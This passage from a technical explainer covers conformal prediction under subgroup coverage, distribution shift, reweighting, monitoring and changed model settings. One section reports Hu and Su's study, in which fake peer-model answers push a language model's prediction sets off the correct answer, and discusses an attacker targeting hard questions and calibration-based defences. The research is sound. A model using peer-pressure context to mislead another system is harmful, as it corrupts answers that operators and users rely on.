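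Quantile regression finds contributions that give every group the right coverage by minimizing a penalty. At an error level of 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Slightly raising one group's contribution lowers the penalty by 0.9 per unit for each member whose score is above its threshold and raises it by 0.1 per unit for each member below. These changes balance at the minimum, so one member in ten is above the threshold and the group has 90% coverage. The same reasoning applies to every group in the family. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new case with each candidate answer in turn. If the only group is the whole population, the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

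With n calibration examples, and scores that don't tie, the coverage within a group lies between two bounds:

1 − α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × group's share of cases)

The lower bound always holds, but small groups may get larger sets than necessary. With 20 groups, the smallest of which makes up 5% of cases, 10,000 calibration examples keep that group's coverage between 90% and 94%. With 1,000 examples, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it does not rule out needlessly large sets.

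These figures are averages over calibration sets. Duchi studied a simpler version that fits the contributions once, without the new case, and proved a guarantee for a single calibrated system. The possible shortfall in a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration examples in it, so a group a quarter the size of another needs about four times as many calibration examples overall to have the same possible shortfall.

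The family can include reweightings of the population as well as groups. Gibbs and colleagues tested this by predicting violent crime rates in communities, with 650 communities for calibration and 200 random splits of the data. They weighted communities in proportion to the share of residents who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage only in the unweighted average, while their method reached it under all four weightings. Their method also improved coverage in the communities where a racial group's share was in the top 10%, although the family didn't include those communities as a group.

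If the family contains infinitely many reweightings, an exact guarantee is again impossible unless the prediction sets are too large to be useful. The method gives up some accuracy in this case, but it can estimate how far coverage will fall short under any particular reweighting, so the user learns where the system is weak before relying on it.

### Bellotti and Zhao's test for bias

Bellotti and Zhao tried to detect and reduce uneven coverage in two tasks. In one, a small neural network predicted people's income bands from their age, education, occupation, sex, race and similar details. In the other, an image classifier diagnosed skin lesions. For each task, they tracked coverage for one majority group and two minority groups, with targets of 80% and 90%.

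One study compared split conformal prediction with Mondrian calibration and Bellotti's IFACM method. IFACM searches for regions where coverage is too high or too low and adjusts the scores there, so it doesn't need a list of groups. All three methods came close to the target coverage on average, but split conformal prediction exceeded it for the majority groups and fell well below it for the minority groups, especially in the income task. The other two methods came close to the target for every group, but their prediction sets were larger.

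This shows that the repairs can work, but it is weaker evidence of bias against particular kinds of people. The minority groups in the income task were Black women and Asian men between 30 and 55 who earned at least $140,000 a year. The majority group was white women over 55 who earned less than $70,000. The model has to predict income, so nobody can tell in advance whether a new person belongs to one of these groups. The low coverage may also be due more to the rarity of high incomes than to race or sex. Comparing high earners of different races would have separated the two explanations. The groups in the skin task have the same problem, since each is defined partly by the true diagnosis.

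Bellotti and Zhao also suggest comparing the size of prediction sets across groups. This can be done without the true outcomes, which may take years to arrive in lending or cancer survival. They treat larger sets for an ethnic minority as a sign of possible bias. But equalizing coverage often makes the sets even larger for groups that are hard to predict. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to approximate how people would act on the sets, and found that equal set sizes were more strongly associated with fairer outcomes than equal coverage was. A user may therefore have to choose which of the two to equalize.

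### The group that nobody named

Guarantees for named groups are arguably enough. The impossibility proofs depend on bizarre groups, such as patients with nothing in common except a strange outcome. Barber and colleagues point out that patients mostly want accuracy for people like themselves. They show that a method can protect every group in a restricted family without excessively wide intervals, if the family is simple enough for the amount of data.

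One such family contains every neighbourhood, meaning all the cases within some distance of a given case. Protecting every neighbourhood may be feasible when a patient's record is a handful of measurements. But a greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions. With fewer than 5,000 labelled photographs, protecting every neighbourhood above a minimum size requires prediction sets as large as those needed to protect every group of that size, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. Lei and Wasserman instead divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate within each one. If answers change smoothly with inputs, coverage approaches the input-conditional ideal as the data grow and the cells shrink. That assumption is hard to check for photographs, and the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of input variables.

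People tend to define groups for legal or social reasons, but a model's errors depend on the difficulty of the task. In the Alzheimer's data, Zhong and colleagues found that coverage with a single threshold fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups at high clinical risk. Across groups defined by sex, age, education and race, the average shortfall was zero, so a hospital that checked only those characteristics could have missed the larger problem. The zero average also hid shortfalls of about five points for people aged 80 and over and up to nine points for people with little education. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) reports low coverage in forecasts of brain volume for Black and Asian participants, as well as for some clinical groups.

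Failures can be concentrated in a group that few people would think to check. In Vovk's spam experiment, the prediction sets missed the true label for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of messages with many. Messages with few dollar signs look more like legitimate email, which had a lower miss rate than spam, so the hardest messages were presumably spam without the usual dollar signs. A group can also depend on how people use the system, such as cases where the model has little confidence or where a doctor decides to operate.

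A guarantee for named groups therefore covers only those groups, and others may still do badly. Methods that search for weak spots automatically, such as IFACM, can reduce this problem. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes another such method, which learns to transform the scores so that they behave similarly across groups. Its coverage within a group approaches the target if the samples are large and the learned transformation succeeds, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that the transformation will succeed.

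Searching for weak groups after calibration can also produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor has 50 labelled cases from each of 40 groups, and the true coverage is 90% in all of them. Each group should have about five misses, but has roughly a 2.5% chance of ten or more. The auditor should therefore expect about one of the 40 groups to have observed coverage of 80% or less by chance. The auditor needs fresh labelled cases from that group to find out whether it has a real problem, and these are hardest to get for rare groups.

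## What happens when the cases met in use differ from the calibration data?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable. But new cases often come from a different population or a later time. On election night, for example, the counties that report first aren't a random sample of all counties. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, simulated this with data from the 2020 US presidential election. They built prediction intervals from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and tested them on the other 1,957. With a target of 90%, full conformal prediction covered the true change in the Democratic vote in only 74.3% of those counties.

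The proof no longer holds, because it requires the new picture's score to be equally likely to take any of the twenty positions in the queue. Suppose the ranger calibrated in summer and the new picture comes from winter, when the light is poor and the model is less sure of the right label. The new score will then tend to fall near the back of the queue, so its chance of being among the 18 lowest is less than 18/20. If 30% of winter pictures have true labels that score above her threshold of 0.72, her coverage in winter is 70%, and labelling more summer pictures won't raise it.

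A shift can also raise coverage, if the new cases are easier. Barber and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. The same step of the proof can fail when someone changes the model's settings after calibration, even if the pictures stay the same.

### How much coverage a shift can remove

The possible loss of coverage depends on how much the distribution of cases met in use differs from that of the calibration data. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common.

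Suppose that in summer 50% of the ranger's animals are foxes, 20% coyotes, 20% dogs and 10% wolves. In winter foxes fall to 40% and wolves rise to 20%, but each species looks the same in photographs. The probability that an animal is a wolf has changed by 0.1, and no event's probability has changed by more, so the total variation distance is 0.1.

Coverage is also the probability of an event, namely that the prediction set contains the true label, so it can't change by more than ten points either. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this bound for calibration examples that all come from one source. The ranger's winter coverage is therefore at least 80%. A system that missed every wolf and nothing else would reach that minimum, with 90% coverage in summer and 80% in winter.

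Barber and colleagues proved a more general bound, which also allows for gradual drift, where each calibration example may come from a slightly different distribution:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / (n + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the ordered list of all n + 1 scores and its distribution after the new case and the i-th calibration example swap places. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new case. For the ranger, this gives a loss of up to 2 × 0.1 × 19/20 = 0.19, so coverage is guaranteed to be at least 71%. This is weaker than the 80% guarantee above because the bound covers many more situations.

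The bound is more useful because it compares scores rather than raw data. If every winter picture contains snow and no summer picture does, the total variation distance between the winter and summer pictures is 1, and a bound based on that distance would be useless. But if the classifier ignores snow, the scores may hardly change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that a score falls below a given value and is often much smaller.

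These bounds explain why conformal prediction often still works under mild shifts, but they can rarely be used to certify a system. To estimate the distance between summer and winter scores, the ranger would need true labels for winter pictures. If she had enough of those, she could recalibrate with them instead.

### Giving recent examples more weight

When conditions drift slowly, old examples are less relevant than new ones. Barber and colleagues therefore give each calibration example a fixed weight between 0 and 1, for instance 0.99 for the latest, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. The threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores, and each distance dᵢ counts in the bound in proportion to example i's weight.

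Suppose the distribution shifts by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001 with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to ten percentage points. With the decaying weights, it allows a fall of up to two points, but the threshold is less stable because the 1,000 examples are then worth only about 200 equally weighted ones.

Decaying weights adapt more slowly to an abrupt change. If conditions changed 100 cases ago, the bound still allows coverage to fall by up to 37 percentage points, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. After 300 cases, the limit is about five points.

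Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target coverage of 90%. Unweighted full conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage, with most of the shortfall in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. Giving recent data more weight raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the underlying model was also fitted with more weight on recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted ones. After the researchers shuffled the data into random order, which makes the data exchangeable, the unweighted method had 89.9% coverage.

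If there is no drift, the coverage guarantee still holds with weights fixed in advance. But the user has to guess the weights, and the guess is good only if recent cases resemble the next one.

### Correcting for a known change in the inputs

The user can do better if she knows exactly how the inputs have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, considered cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each input x a weight w(x), which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. The weights are then scaled to add up to one:

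pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)]

where x is the new input. The threshold is the smallest calibration score at which the weights of all scores up to that point add up to at least 1 − α. The new case's own weight counts as if its score were infinite, which is the weighted version of the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

Suppose the ranger's camera takes 75% of its pictures in daylight and 25% in low light during summer, but 50% in each during winter. A daylight picture then has weight 0.50/0.75 = 2/3 and a low-light picture has weight 0.50/0.25 = 2. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can use 1 and 3. Of her 19 calibration pictures, 14 were taken in daylight and five in low light. The low-light pictures scored 0.38, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91.

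For a new low-light picture, the weights total 14 + 15 + 3 = 32, and the threshold must cover 90% of that, or 28.8. The scores up to 0.72 have a total weight of 26, so the threshold rises to 0.91, where the total is 29. The prediction set for the dusk picture from the first example grows from "fox, coyote" to "fox, coyote, dog".

If low-light pictures made up 60% of the winter total, each would have 4.5 times the weight of a daylight picture. The new picture's share of the total weight would then be 4.5/41, or 11%. This exceeds the error level, so no finite threshold would be high enough, and the set would contain all four labels. Weighted conformal prediction can thus produce a set that gives no information when too little of the calibration data resembles the new case.

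The method corrects the step that failed by making the chance that a particular one of the twenty pictures is the new one, given the pictures in no particular order, proportional to its weight instead of 1/20. The coverage guarantee is then exact again, provided that the weights are right and every kind of input met in use can also occur in the calibration data. In the ranger's case, it also requires that only the proportions of daylight and low-light pictures differ between summer and winter, while the pictures within each group stay alike. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas with a version for changes in how common each answer is, which would suit the increase in wolves.

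Users rarely know the weights, but they can estimate them without new labels by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p), so an input with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a shift they constructed. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form assumed by one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights. Weighting also made coverage vary more from one calibration set to another, because unequal weights reduce the effective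 number of examples. A common estimate of that number is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which for the ranger's 19 pictures is 29²/59, or about 14.

### What happens when the weights are wrong

If the classifier estimates the weights badly, the guarantee weakens by an amount the user can't measure without the true weights. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) proves that coverage falls by no more than the average relative error in the weights over the new cases. Weights that are off by 15% on average could therefore reduce the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 75%.

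Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, trace the loss to weight estimates that can overfit and to a few examples with enormous weights that can decide the threshold almost alone. They cap the weights and then aim for slightly more coverage than the user wants, by an amount they estimate from the data. This gives a guarantee for one calibrated system as well as on average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that running the weighted method at a stricter level also gives such a guarantee. The theory in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) allows users to estimate the weights from the calibration inputs, but only if the weights follow a formula with a fixed set of parameters, an assumption that would be hard to justify for photographs.

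Reweighting usually seems to work well in simulations, where the shifts are simpler than real ones. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) compares 11 procedures on artificial data with up to 20 input variables, where the new inputs are either more or less spread out than the calibration inputs. The unweighted procedures could miss the target coverage by a wide margin, while the weighted ones recovered it.

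### A comparison on engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods, four of them conformal, on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. With no shift, training and test data came from a random split. Under a soft shift, the test cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as air temperature, but still mostly overlapped with the training data. Under a hard shift, they came from conditions with little or no training data, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training set. The target coverage was 95%.

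| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted quantile regression, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

The Gaussian process is a model whose error bars widen for inputs far from its training data. Its 75% coverage under hard shift came from intervals that averaged two-thirds the width of the whole range of possible answers.

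The weighted method did best, but under hard shift it returned an infinite interval for 85% of cases. For most of the datasets this is the right response, since the calibration data contain no information about the new conditions. The few finite intervals it returned weren't always reliable. On old concrete, it gave finite intervals for about 3% of cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength, though this figure is based on about eight cases per run.

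The method also refused many cases under soft shift, including 54% on a dataset about the heating of buildings and 76% on one about yacht hulls. The cause was the small effective number of calibration examples, rather than errors in the estimated weights. Lawal and colleagues knew the true weights for six of the datasets, and with those the method refused slightly more cases (28%, against 26% with estimated weights). More labelled data would therefore have helped, but better estimates of the weights wouldn't have made much difference.

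The heating data show why ordinary calibration fails under hard shift. The models learned from buildings with glazing of up to 25% and then predicted the heating load at 40%. Methods based on decision trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, so their predictions averaged 22.8 kWh/m² where the true figure was 25.4. Split conformal prediction had only 3% coverage there, because its margin was based on errors for the earlier buildings and was usually too small to make up for the low predictions.

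Reweighting can't correct a change in the relation between inputs and answers. One dataset came from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. The models were trained on readings from before December 2004 and then used through the winter. Almost all the winter readings were within the earlier range, but cold weather and the sensor's ageing changed what a given reading meant. Monthly coverage for conformalized quantile regression fell to between 86% and 93% from December to March, and tests on earlier months had shown no sign of this drop. The weighted method still achieved 95% coverage on the 32% of winter cases it answered, but no theorem guaranteed this.

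### Reweighting for language models

Weights are especially hard to estimate for text, because nearly every prompt is unique. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train a classifier to tell the calibration prompts from a batch of unlabelled prompts on the new subject, and turn its output into weights as before.

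Even then, a prompt on an unfamiliar subject could get such a large weight that the set would contain every answer. To prevent this, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. This makes the sets more useful but gives up the exact guarantee of weighted conformal prediction. It leaves a bound like that of Barber and colleagues, which depends on total variation distances that nobody can measure without labels from the new subject.

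The experiment used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with six options per question and a coverage target of 90%. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, which are now several generations old. With standard conformal prediction, every model had some pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and removed much of the shortfall, mostly where it had been worst, but made the prediction sets modestly larger.

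This seems a real improvement, but it does not certify coverage, since some pairs still fell short. Lowering the cap on the new prompt's weight could leave coverage short under large shifts, while raising it made the sets grow quickly for little extra coverage. Lin and colleagues compared their method mainly with standard conformal prediction, so it is unclear how much of the gain another correction would have achieved. Open-ended answers would also need different scores.

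### Adjusting the error level as true answers arrive

If the true answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can correct itself without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises the level by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

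The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so it can't miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and αₜ falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

αₜ after T cases = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses)

and rearranging this, with the limits on αₜ, gives

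|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chose. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, or 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases. Most of that margin allows for too few misses, which means that the sets are larger than necessary. By the same calculation, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the cases so far by at most 21, so the first 1,000 cases can include at most 121 misses.

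But failures can come in long runs even when the average is correct. The next table shows 40 of the ranger's pictures, with a larger step size of 0.05 to keep the example short. The sets for the first 36 pictures contain the right animal, and the last four pictures show wolves.

| Picture | Working error level αₜ | Does the set contain the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | yes |
| 2 to 36 | rises from 0.105 to 0.275 | yes, every time |
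| 37 | 0.280 | no |
| 38 | 0.235 | no |
| 39 | 0.190 | no |
| 40 | 0.145 | no |
| 41 | 0.100 | not yet known |

Four misses in 40 is exactly 10%, and the working level is back where it started. With the smaller step size of 0.005, the method could have 900 successes followed by 100 misses in a row and still average exactly 10%. Every success loosens the standard, so the easy cases leave the method less prepared for the hard ones. The long-run average alone also doesn't guarantee useful sets, because a system that returned every possible answer nine times and no answer the tenth time would meet the 10% target.

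In practice the method does much better than this. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate each day, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. Coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks they examined. With a fixed error level, coverage strayed far from the target for several stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis.

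A larger step size lets the method adapt faster but makes the prediction sets swing between too small and too large. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes performance as highly sensitive to the step size and lists several later methods that tune it automatically.

Tuning doesn't remove the need for the true answers to arrive promptly. A share price is known the next day, but a hospital may wait years to learn whether a cancer has returned. If the true answers arrive 500 patients late, the first 500 patients after a change get prediction sets based on the old conditions. If doctors follow up only some patients, the average applies only to them, and the rest may be quite different.

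### Raising an alarm when the miss rate rises

With fewer or slower labels, a user can at least watch for problems. Bellotti and Zhao recommend an alarm that goes off when new data stop being exchangeable with the old. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) object that many such changes are harmless. A classifier that ignores the background, for example, does not need retraining because snow appears there. They instead test whether the model's risk, or average loss, has risen by more than the user will tolerate. This risk can be the share of prediction sets that miss the true label.

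The procedure first uses held-out data to calculate an upper limit on the original risk. As true labels arrive, it calculates a lower limit on the current risk and raises an alarm when this exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. Checking an ordinary statistical test every day would eventually produce a false alarm, so the procedure uses limits that hold at all times at once. If the risk never rises beyond the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most a level the user chooses, such as 5%.

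This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee quick detection. Suppose a hospital found a miss rate of 10% in 1,000 held-out cases and tolerates a rise of five percentage points. With Hoeffding's inequality and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the original rate could be as high as 14.3%, so the hospital needs evidence that the current rate exceeds 19.3%. The table gives the approximate number of labelled cases needed if the hospital checks only once.

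| Miss rate after the change | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37,000 |
| 25% | 570 |
| 30% | 160 |

Continuous checking requires more cases than this, and the sharper inequalities that Podkopaev and Ramdas use require fewer. Either way, a doubling of the miss rate could go undetected for a very long time, and a tripling might affect a few hundred patients before it is detected. Any wait for the true labels adds to this delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats shortening the average delay as a goal, alongside limiting false alarms.

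A long record of low risk can delay the alarm further. When conditions may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the hospital's miss rate was 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumped to 30%, it would take about 870 more patients for the average to pass 19.3%. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every case and sounding the alarm when any of the tests detects a rise. The user then has to accept occasional false alarms and choose how far apart they should be on average.

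An alarm also doesn't supply a new threshold. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) partly addresses this with a method that monitors many candidate thresholds at once and marks each one as unreliable when the evidence against it is strong enough. The user can then move to a stricter threshold that is still unmarked. But a threshold may be unmarked only because too few labels have arrived to rule it out.

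## What happens when the system or its surroundings change?

Calibration sets a threshold for the scores that one particular system produces. A language model's scores depend on its trained weights, the prompt, the settings and any other text the model reads before it answers. If one of these changes, the scores can change even when the questions and their correct answers stay the same, and the coverage guarantee then no longer applies.

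Temperature is one such setting. It controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest answers, and a lower temperature favours them more. Suppose a software update lowers the temperature of the ranger's classifier from 1 to 0.5. This squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The picture taken at dusk then gives:

| Temperature | fox | coyote | dog | wolf | Prediction set |
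|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (at calibration) | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.04 | fox, coyote |
| 0.5 (after the update) | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 | fox |

The set still includes only labels with a probability of at least 28%, so "coyote" drops out. If the animal was a coyote, the set no longer contains the correct label, although the picture, the model's training and the order of the four labels have not changed.

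### Running the same model with different settings

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how much coverage can fall under inference-time model shift, by which they mean a change in the distribution of scores that comes only from how the operator runs the model. They tested eight small language models, with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Each model ran under twelve settings, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Operators often lower the precision to save memory, and temperatures vary with software defaults and users' choices.

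The next table shows average coverage across the eight models, run at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same setting | Calibrated under another setting, average | Calibrated under the worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard general knowledge) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
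| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

An unlucky calibration set can't explain the drop on MMLU-Pro, because with the 2,500 questions used there, coverage varies by less than a percentage point from one draw to another. But the calibration settings differed in both temperature and precision, so the averages don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

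The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model and the task. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94.6% coverage with the wrong calibration settings, which was above the target. But with the worst calibration settings, its coverage was only 22% when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures in use. Its prediction sets then contained 0.22 labels on average, so more than three-quarters of them were empty. This was probably because the threshold came from very confident outputs, and at a higher temperature few labels had enough probability to pass it.

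An operator who knows the setting in advance can calibrate under that setting. If the setting may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest repair is maximum-threshold calibration, in which the operator calibrates separately under each setting that might occur and always uses the largest resulting threshold. Raising a threshold never removes an answer from a set, so each set contains everything that the correct threshold for the current setting would have kept. Coverage is therefore at least 90% under every setting on the list. The same labelled questions can be used for all twelve calibrations, so the method needs more computation but no more labels.

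It makes the sets larger. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the sets in the first comparison grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 answers, because the low-temperature settings already had some of the largest thresholds. Averaged over all four temperatures, they grew from 7.1 to 8.9, with about 98% coverage. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, they grew from 2.0 to 3.8. Sets that large are of little use, so fixing the setting is better when the operator can.

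Calibrating once on a mixture of all twelve settings takes less work, but it guarantees coverage only on average over that mixture. On MMLU-Pro, it gave 68.6% coverage at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. Neither method guarantees coverage in a setting the operator didn't include.

### Reading other models' answers

Many systems now let several language models see one another's answers before each gives its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then tested the resulting threshold on other questions, adding an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the invented models disagreed with one another, or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

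Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift: the distribution of questions stays the same, but the surrounding context changes how the model scores their answers. In their example, the prediction set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. A model answering alone gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, so the set contains it. After the model reads its peers' answers, the correct answer drops to 0.25 and the wrong one rises to 0.70, so the set contains only the wrong answer.

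With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma-2-9B still had 90% coverage under peer pressure, while Qwen2.5-7B had 61%. The two were almost equally confident when they answered alone, but the peers lowered Qwen's probability for the correct answer about five times as much as Gemma's. A short test of how often a model switches its answer under pressure predicted the loss of coverage better than the model's confidence, although this comparison involved only six models at a time.

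The loss can be counted exactly:

coverage lost = share of correct answers pushed out of the sets − share pulled in

In one run, peers who were wrong pushed 19.8% of the correct answers out of the prediction sets and brought 3.2% in, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. Peers who disagreed pushed out 2.0% and brought in 6.1%, so coverage rose by 4.1 points. The effect of a temperature change can be counted the same way. Coverage changes only when scores cross the threshold, so a small change in scores near the threshold can lower coverage even when a large change elsewhere may not.

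Overall coverage can again be better than coverage for some cases. Hu and Su pooled the four models by averaging their probabilities. Under pressure, the pooled predictor's overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%. In a subgroup of questions on which it had low confidence in the correct answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. They call the 76% reassuring for anyone monitoring the system, which seems wrong when the target is 90%. But an operator would need the correct answers to detect even the overall drop, and would need to examine the right subgroup to detect the larger one. Where a system refers uncertain cases to a human, the same shift can make it confident enough to act on a wrong answer instead.

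Reweighting the calibration examples, the usual correction for a known change in the inputs, has no effect here. The questions are as probable in use as in calibration, so every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. Counting the peers' messages as part of the input would not help, because the calibration data contain no examples with such messages to reweight. Hu and Su add that an attacker can keep changing the messages, so there is no fixed distribution from which to calculate weights.

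Calibrating under the same kind of peer pressure restored the pooled predictor's coverage to 90% overall and to 84% in the subgroup, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answers. Hu and Su argue that such calibration is rarely practical because the operator would have to know which questions an attacker will choose.

That objection seems too strong. The operator could use the looser threshold for every question, which is maximum-threshold calibration with "alone" and "under pressure" as the two settings. Coverage would then be at least 90% in both conditions, averaged over all questions. The operator would still have to anticipate what the peers' messages will look like, and an attacker who concentrates on hard questions could push coverage on those below 90%. The prediction sets would also be larger when nobody is attacking.

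### Systems that choose their own data

Some systems affect the data they later receive. For instance, a protein-design model proposes a protein, a laboratory measures how well it works, and the model uses the result to propose another. Each proposal depends on earlier results, so the proteins aren't exchangeable.

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that conformal prediction can in principle handle this and almost any other dependence. Their method starts with the calibration examples and the new case in no particular order, and asks how likely each one is to be the new case:

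weight of example i = (total probability of the orders in which i comes last) / (total probability of all orders)

The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores, as it is after reweighting for a change in the inputs. If every order is equally probable, each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the result is ordinary conformal prediction. The theorem requires only that the data have a joint probability density.

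To use the theorem, however, someone has to know that density and calculate the weights. People usually choose conformal prediction because they don't know the distribution of their data, so they are even less likely to know the density than to have exchangeable data. Calculating the weights involves every possible order of the data, and the ranger's 19 calibration pictures and one new picture can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues say that the general version is impractical.

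The problem is easier when the system itself picks the next input. Suppose the relation between a protein's sequence and its performance stays the same, and only the choice of sequences depends on past results. The unknown part of the probability is then the same for every ordering of the data and cancels out of the weights. The weights depend only on the probability that the system would have picked each sequence, which its designers can calculate because they wrote the selection rule.

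The exact calculation still grows very quickly. With 32 calibration examples and ten later choices added to them, it involves about 5 × 10¹⁵ terms. Prinster and colleagues therefore include only the last few choices. Including only the last three reduces the count to about 69,000 but makes the guarantee approximate.

One test of the new method simulated the design of fluorescent proteins over ten steps, using a complete library of measured variants. Ordinary split conformal prediction lost coverage, and so did a correction that accounts for only the latest choice. Accounting for the last three or four choices kept coverage at or above the target, but some intervals were infinitely wide because the system had moved into regions with too little calibration data. In a second experiment, a model chose which examples to have labelled over 70 steps. The new method again kept its coverage, while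 the adaptive method that adjusts its error level after each miss fell short.

Prinster and colleagues avoided the infinite intervals by limiting how far the system could move from familiar inputs at each step. Conformal policy control develops this idea further. They describe a general conflict between acting and measuring, because control causes change while statistics requires consistency.

### When people react to the system

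The weights above are not enough if the relation between inputs and answers also changes. A loan can help a borrower through a bad month or add to debts they can't repay, so a bank's lending rule affects who later defaults. Other road users likewise react to how a self-driving car moves.

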